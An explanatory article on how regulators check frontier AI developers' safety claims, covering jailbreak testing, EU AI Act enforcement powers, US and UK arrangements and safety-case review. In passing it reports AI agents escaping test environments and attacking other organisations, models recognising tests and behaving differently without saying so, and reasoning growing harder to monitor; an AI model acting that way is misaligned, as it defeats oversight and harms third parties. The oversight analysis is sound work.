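# How regulators test frontier AI developers' safety claims

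## What counts as a safety claim, and what would refute it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies "general-purpose" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering expert questions in science. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models. When one of them releases a new model, it usually states publicly how much danger the model poses. That statement is a safety claim, meaning a claim that a given risk from a given model, used in given conditions, stays below a given level. These claims mostly concern severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

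Developers support these claims with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Developers publish the results in a system card, a public document that accompanies a release and can be more than 300 pages long. The EU Code of Practice requires each company that signs it to produce a model report, which sets out the company's risk assessment and safeguards for one model.

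*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Under this definition, a collection of relevant information isn't a safety case unless the developer also explains why the information is sufficient.

The developer trains the model, writes the claim and decides when to release. An evaluator runs tests. It may be the developer's own staff, a contractor, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models but has no legal power to stop a release. An auditor is an outsider who checks whether the company followed its own procedures and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The regulator is the public authority that can demand information or restrict a release, as far as the law allows. One body can hold two of these roles.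 Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes both reviews a safety case and makes the decision.

### The five parts of a claim

A checkable safety claim specifies the model version, the conditions of use, the risk, the acceptable level of that risk and the evidence. The claim about cyberattacks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much each of these details matters.

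Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers set in training). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners with the cyber safeguards off, and released Fable 5 to the public with them on. With the safeguards off, the model wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials against the JavaScript engine of a Firefox version with known flaws. So the claim about the risk of somebody using the model for offensive hacking covers only Fable 5, and only while its classifiers run and pass suspicious requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

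The claim is least specific about what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic called jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. An outsider can test the second statement, but neither defines how much harm would be too much. By contrast, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case treats a risk as unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. That threshold is precise, but no current test of a language model could measure a probability so small. Companies across the industry are often vague about acceptable risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the risk policies of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% for defining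 how much risk it would tolerate.

Much of the evidence came from a different model. Most of the outside testers attacked a variant of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic disclosed this, and the substitution may well be harmless, but the version tested doesn't fully match the one in the claim.

A safety claim is hard to refute unless it specifies the model version, the setting and how much harm is tolerable. If any of these is missing, the developer can answer whatever a critic finds by saying that it concerned another version or setting, or that the amount of harm was tolerable.

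### "No universal jailbreak was found in testing"

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give output that its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic claimed in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, after thousands of hours of attempts in total.

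According to the system card, participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak the Opus 4.8 variant, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. UK AISI's testers got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task from the model, but not reliably a whole long task. They were still working on this when Fable 5 launched.

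What would refute the claim depends on which of three statements the reader takes it to be.

| Finding | "Testers found none before launch" | "Finding one takes experts several days" | "None exists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that unlocks only routine defensive work | stands | stands | stands |
| A jailbreak that unlocks one harmful task | stands | stands | stands |
| A universal jailbreak that specialists find after two months of work | stands | stands | refuted |
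| A universal jailbreak that an expert finds in an afternoon, after launch | stands | refuted | refuted |
| Records of a tester who reported a universal jailbreak before launch | refuted | depends on the effort it took | refuted |

Taken literally, Anthropic's claim is about the past, so almost nothing that happens after launch can refute it. Anthropic never claimed that no universal jailbreak exists, and it expects that people will eventually find some. The claim worth testing is about how much effort it takes to find one. Evidence can refute a claim of that kind. For example, CybersecAsia, a trade news site, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours.

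A failed search for universal jailbreaks gives a regulator only an upper bound on how quickly testers find them. Suppose testers find them at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003. So 1,000 hours without a find rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate faster than about one per 330 hours. They don't rule out one per 500 hours, and a product with hundreds of millions of users can attract far more than 500 hours of hostile effort. Even this bound is generous, because it assumes that attackers work as the testers did. The contest participants had no programmatic access to the model and could not rewind a conversation after a block, but a real attacker might be able to do both.

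The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. It adds that this result does not certify that either model is safe. This is a better way to state such a claim because readers can see where the search stopped.

FAR.AI also counts a jailbreak as universal once it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Anthropic's system card requires a universal jailbreak to unblock "most or all cyber tasks". UK AISI's early jailbreak might have passed the FAR.AI threshold for single questions, but the findings in the system card don't include the success rate needed to check. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones, and classifies every reported jailbreak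 of Fable 5 as minor, including the one from Amazon that preceded the government's order. The sorting is reasonable, but Anthropic was judging evidence against its own safety claim.

### Absolute and marginal claims

A safety claim can be absolute, such as "the risk is low", or marginal, such as "the risk is no higher than with models already available". A marginal claim concerns only the difference from some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

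Developers make both absolute and marginal claims. Anthropic made an absolute claim when it rated the risk from Mythos 5 acting against human intentions as "very low", and a marginal one when it concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, bases part of its argument on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk the company had already assessed. An error in the Fable 5 assessment would therefore carry over to the Opus 5 assessment.

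This approach is reasonable because comparing two models is feasible, whereas nobody can reliably estimate the absolute risk of catastrophes, which are rare and depend on circumstances.

When the baseline is a rival's product, a claim can become true or false without any change to the model it describes. Anthropic illustrates this with its draft scale for jailbreak severity. If a jailbroken model had discovered the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, the jailbreak would have rated as serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. The same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same logic, everyone else's marginal claims become easier to meet when a rival releases a poorly guarded model and harder when a rival tightens its safeguards.

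The wording of the jailbreak claim has since changed in this direction. For Fable 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" refers to the draft scale, a jailbreak that unlocked every blocked task would not refute the new claim, as long as other available tools could already do those tasks.

Williams and colleagues object that judging a model's risk against competitors' models lets safety standards decline. They found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing risk) allowed such comparisons, openly or by implication. Each company can weaken its safeguards a little, correctly judge its own contribution to be small, and leave the next company a worse baseline. If every release added 5% to the total risk, fifteen releases would double it, though no single decision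 would look reckless. Standards can also drop suddenly if one careless company sets the baseline for all. FAR.AI's tests put the estimated cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $24, which suggests how low that baseline can be.

The comparison is also hard to get right, since a company rarely knows what safeguards a rival has. Even if the comparison is correct, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two models together.

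The GovAI brief argues from incentives and does not document any company lowering its safeguards under such a clause. OpenAI's version also requires the company to announce any such change and stay more protective than the rival in question. The choice of baseline matters more than the use of one, because standards rise when new products are compared with the best on the market and can fall when they are compared with the worst. European transport regulators also apply a marginal test, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

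### Why a regulator can't rely on the developer's word

The developer holds most of the evidence, chooses most of the tests and earns money from the release. Anthropic wrote the tasks that most outside testers of Fable 5 attempted, and it published UK AISI's findings in its own document. To its credit, Anthropic included awkward findings, but readers depended on its willingness to do so. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

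Even an honest safety claim could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. Anthropic measured significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and the model did not always state it.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the developer or the regulator prevails. Buhl and colleagues put it on the developer. In their account, a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. The opposite rule lets a model onto the market unless the regulator can show that it is dangerous. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because the developer holds the evidence, but nobody can prove the absence of every jailbreak, so a strict regulator could block any model forever. Putting it on the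 regulator avoids that problem but requires the party with the least information to build the case. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Whoever carries the burden of proof, the regulator needs to judge how much new evidence should change its view of a claim. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

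Take an invented example. Of 100 safety claims, 10 are defective, meaning that the evidence doesn't support them. A reviewer flags 80% of the defective claims and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones. That makes 8 correct flags and 18 false alarms, so a flagged claim is defective with probability 8/26, or 31%. In terms of odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = (10/90) × (0.80/0.20) = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

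Most flagged claims are sound, even though the reviewer is fairly good, because far more claims were sound to begin with. A flag still triples the probability of a defect, to 31%, and only 2 in 74 of the claims the reviewer passes are defective. At 31%, an authority that must show a defect is more likely than not can't act, but a developer that must show its claim is sound hasn't done so either.

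A flag from a second reviewer of the same quality would raise the figure to 64% if the two reviewers err independently. The second flag would add much less if both reviewers worked from the same test results supplied by the developer.

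## What can regulators demand, and what have they done?

A second opinion on a safety claim is most useful when it is based on evidence the developer didn't supply. An authority can get such evidence only if the law entitles it to or the developer agrees. The four most important powers are to see the developer's documents, test the model, require an outside reviewer, and stop or restrict a release. The table describes these powers as of December 2026.

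| Authority | See documents | Test the model | Require an outside reviewer | Stop or restrict a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | By law | By law | By law for experts it appoints itself; through a voluntary code for evaluators the developer hires | By law |
| US states | By law in California, and in New York from January 2027 | No such power in the California or New York law | By law in Illinois from 2028 | No such power in the California or New York law, only fines |
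| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | By law, in an investigation | No dedicated power | Only through an order or settlement | Only against an unfair or deceptive practice |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has a legal power in every column of the table. The US government used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, but none of the US bodies in the table has a standing power to order such a suspension.

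### The EU's powers, article by article

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

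Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that deliberately or carelessly omits unfavourable findings from its answer risks a fine, even if its model is safe. This power is limited because the Commission has to know what to ask for and can receive only what someone at the company has recorded or remembers.

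Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may do this either to assess compliance, if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It may have independent experts run the tests and demand access to the model, including the source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds, so a developer can't nominally comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the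 tests, because a developer that read the logs would learn which weaknesses the Commission suspected and could block the tested prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

These powers would remove most of the limits on Fable 5's outside testers. The Commission's testers could demand programmatic access, the ability to rewind a conversation after a block, and the model the developer sells rather than a stand-in.

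Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable because many experienced testers have worked for the companies they would be examining. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whom to appoint.

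If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 allows it to ask the developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an Article 92 evaluation. Oddly, a recall request only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

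The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a faster route. In urgent cases, it may order interim measures before it opens any proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer broke the Act. This requires less than full proof of a breach, so the authority in the earlier invented example might be able to act on a 31% probability of a defect.

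The interim power has two weaknesses. First, the Commission must identify an infringement as well as a danger, which may be hard if a developer followed every procedure and its model is still dangerous. Second, the power appears in the implementing regulation, not in the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines, so a developer under such an order could argue in court that procedural rules can't create a power to block a product.

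Outside experts and businesses can alert the AI Office to problems. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to this panel. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Businesses that build products on a model have a separate right to complain under Article 89.

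Article 101 of the Act caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. The 7% figure in some accounts of the Act applies to banned uses of AI, not to these duties.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings, and the developer then has at least 21 days to answer in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act therefore requires the developer to assess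 its risks and show how it did so, but the Commission has the burden of proving a breach before it imposes a fine.

### The model report and the outside evaluator

The Act only briefly covers how a developer should assess risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) gives the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. According to a Commission FAQ on its enforcement powers, most of the relevant developers have signed.

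A signatory must give the AI Office a model report for each model it brings to market. The report must include the risk assessment and safeguards, a justification for going ahead, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer be valid. That last requirement makes the report more useful to a critic than a typical system card. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish only high-level summaries, when these are needed to reduce risks, and don't have to do so for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

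Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess the model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what the evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks a capability or its safeguards are blocking it.

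The first of two exemptions covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. The developer must know the earlier model well and know of no difference that would raise the risk, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability. The exemption gives legal effect to a marginal claim, which compares a model's risk with that of an earlier one. This makes sense for small updates, because repeating a full outside review for each one would take up scarce testers' time. But it also means that one outside review can support a series of later models, each of which the developer compares with an accepted predecessor. If that review missed something, no outsider has to look again until the developer reports a higher score.

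A developer is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

How often developers can use this second exemption depends on how many evaluators there are. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) described the field as "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum's members are frontier developers, and the shortage it describes would help them qualify for the exemption. The claim was probably fair in 2025, but it looks weaker now. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluator qualifications in July 2026, partly for their experience in evaluating models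 for systemic risk. Some may not be independent enough or may not want the work, but a developer that cannot find an evaluator will have to explain why.

That workshop was held to develop a system for scoring evaluators. In its report on the event, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the AI Office says that evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and must be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office still calls its views provisional. Each added requirement shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators and makes it easier for a developer to say that it found none. Strict criteria would work better if the Office also published a list of organisations that meet them.

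### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's FAQ calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the first tool of choice, and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where these talks aren't enough. The talks had been running for about a year when those powers took effect.

The Commission took its first formal step within weeks, sending information requests under Article 91. The legal-news site Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported that they were sent on 26 August. The requests may have been announced on the later date, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about them that weekend.

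Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak's report suggests that more than 30 companies had to answer questions about safety, security and training. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it questioned more than 30 companies about safety and copyright, but gives no breakdown by subject. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks about copyright and training data. Mondaq says the Commission sent separate safety questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it didn't name. Mondaq's version is the most plausible, since far fewer than 30 companies build frontier models. Using the figure as the number of developers under safety scrutiny therefore probably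 overstates that number several times over.

The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, all of which are central to the Code. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November.

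In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

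Regulators may know little even when companies have a duty to report incidents. Explaining the new questions, Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports they owed, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, even an honest answer to an information request could be badly incomplete.

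In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore used its Article 91 power to request information, but not yet its power to test or restrict a model.

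It's also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during the companies' internal tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission's likely position is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the research exemption covers internal testing, the Commission will have much weaker powers over the most capable models, which developers often use internally for months before any release, than over models on sale.

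The Commission's capacity is a further limit. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 people oversee several companies that each release several models a year. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, note that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Until the EU does so, the access that the implementing regulation allows is mostly theoretical, because examining model weights requires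 staff with the expertise to do it.

### State laws and federal agreements in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so statutory duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which they used outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, an area where the EU's authority is disputed.

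SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, including safety claims. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. But SB 53 doesn't give the state power to test models, so the attorney general would have to prove a statement false using documents, whistleblowers' accounts or other people's research. A vague claim would also be safer for the developer than a precise one, because it is harder to prove false.

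New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on transparency and incident reporting, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law obliges a developer to hire an outside reviewer. Illinois's SB 315 does, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures than to checking a safety claim about a particular model, since a developer may release several models between audits. How much the audits reveal will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether the auditors can examine the models or only the paperwork.

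Two California bills have addressed those questions. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm that its model caused. The defence was meant to reward developers for accepting review instead of compelling them to. The danger is that certifiers would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it is to be lenient. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, set rules on their independence and created a way for people to report misconduct. Such a register would do for auditors roughly what the AI Office's scoring system is meant to do for evaluators.

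At the federal level, CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to their models before and after release. The current cooperation is based on a 2026 executive order. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't by itself force a private company to hand over a model, and a later president can revoke it. A developer may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer and can restrict exports, but that pressure doesn't give CAISI a right to any particular kind of access.

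The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, and no authority can fine a company for breaking the Accord itself. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

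The FTC might still be able to act on a broken promise. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and in privacy cases it has long treated companies' broken public promises as deception. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one, or that called a model safe when its own tests showed otherwise. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the FTC can compel documents and testimony in an investigation. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). But as a consumer-protection and competition agency, the FTC would need outside help to judge whether a technical claim about jailbreaks was misleading.

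### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

UK AISI, part of a government department, is one of the most experienced public testing bodies, but it isn't backed by a frontier AI statute. It examines models because developers let it. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

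Voluntary access can be extensive. UK AISI was testing Fable 5 before its launch, and later tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. A legal demand might not have produced that access any sooner, and cooperation probably helped, since the developer's engineers know how to set up the model for a test.

But a developer can also refuse. Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it broke no law. UK AISI had no power to insist. An institute in this position also has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer that dislikes one report can withhold the next model. This doesn't mean that UK AISI has softened any finding, but outsiders have no way to check when the developer has a say in what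 is published.

### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside frontier companies, as Martino Lena notes.

The AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) for a January 2027 workshop defines an embedded evaluation as one that gives qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office suggests that this access could include models used only internally, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

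An evaluator with this access can find events that nobody reported. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment during a training run, and the engineers mistake this for a software bug, restart the run and file no report. The Commission could then ask for every incident report and get a complete and honest answer that omits the event. An embedded evaluator could find the agent's connections in the logs, or hear about the restart from the engineers. Virkkunen described this gap when she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

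Someone present during training can also object while changes are still easy to make, whereas a model report arrives after the main decisions, when the developer has a launch date to keep. They can see which tests the company ran but chose not to report. Seeing those tests matters a great deal for a claim like "no universal jailbreak was found", which a single unreported result could refute.

The Commission already has some of this power. Under the implementing regulation, it can demand the same access as the developer's employees for an Article 92 evaluation. But it first needs one of the two legal grounds, and the access serves that evaluation's objectives. Embedded evaluators would already be at the developer before anyone had a specific suspicion.

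The three proposals differ in who controls the evaluators. Under the Anthropic and OpenAI pledges, the company invites them in and can ask them to leave, unless a contract or law provides otherwise. Under Hungary's proposal, they would answer to a public authority. Either kind of evaluator could become too sympathetic to the company staff they see every day. The AI Office raises this problem in its call and mentions cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possible safeguards. It also asks what evaluators should be free to publish, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions. These details will largely determine whether the public learns anything from an embedded evaluator. An evaluator with full access can improve a company's behaviour without publishing anything, but can't help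 a regulator or customer judge the company's claims that way.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

Regulators also need a standard to compare the evidence with, which better access doesn't provide. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office enforces the Act using definitions it has little power over. Under the Code, developers largely decide what level of risk is acceptable, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Even with perfect access, an authority could therefore end up confirming only that a company met its own standard.

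Her clearest example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refuses in tests of dangerous capabilities, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, a cautious choice that assumes the model was capable, and disclosed that it had done so. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an identical model. The developer is choosing whether to risk overstating or understating the model's capabilities, but in a system card the choice looks like a technical detail.

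In another of her examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. The company treated the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends, as the main safeguard. Better measurement could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but not how much deterioration is acceptable. Extra evaluators would still be grading the model against OpenAI's judgment of what is acceptable.

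The objection is right about the Code but overstates how far the Code binds the Commission. In an Article 92 evaluation, the AI Office can choose its own tests and decide how to count refusals. The Act, not any company, sets the standard for ordering a developer to reduce a risk, which is a serious and substantiated concern at EU level. The Code also requires signatories to justify their criteria, so the Office can reject a weak justification. In practice, though, it's much easier to show that a company broke its own threshold than that the threshold was too lax. The Commission also hasn't yet shown that it will run an evaluation using its own tests and criteria.

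Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where developers make value judgments. She doesn't want the Office to set safety standards itself, because the technology moves too fast. Developers would have to state at each point what they chose and why, and the Office could then compare companies and question the outliers. This would take little effort and make it harder to pass off a value judgment as a matter of method. It wouldn't help much if most developers made the same lax choice, because the Office would then see the more careful companies as the outliers.

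## How does a reviewer test a safety case?

A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion. More testing of the model can help, but a reviewer can find a missing definition or a bad inference just by reading.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often lay out a safety case as a tree, in a format they call claims-arguments-evidence. The main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for public release", is at the top. Narrower claims sit below it, with an argument for why they together establish the claim above. The evidence, such as test results, is at the bottom.

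Setting out the argument as a tree makes it harder to skip steps. In ordinary prose, a developer can go straight from "testers found no universal jailbreak" to "the safeguards are adequate". In the tree, it also has to state that the testers were as skilled and well equipped as likely attackers, which a reviewer can then check.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a stricter method that builds on this format. It favours deductive arguments, in which the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are true. Developers must also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the case, and record how they answered each one. A finished case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion.

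*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from defeaters that undercut it. Suppose a developer claims that no expert can jailbreak its model within a day. An expert who jailbreaks the model in an afternoon rebuts the claim. Learning that the testers had no programmatic access undercuts it, because the claim may still be true but the tests no longer support it. The developer can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but must change the claim or the model if a rebuttal is sound.

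### Why a reviewer should try to break the case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her view that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He also wrote of a "culture of paper safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes this phrase to describe companies whose staff write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

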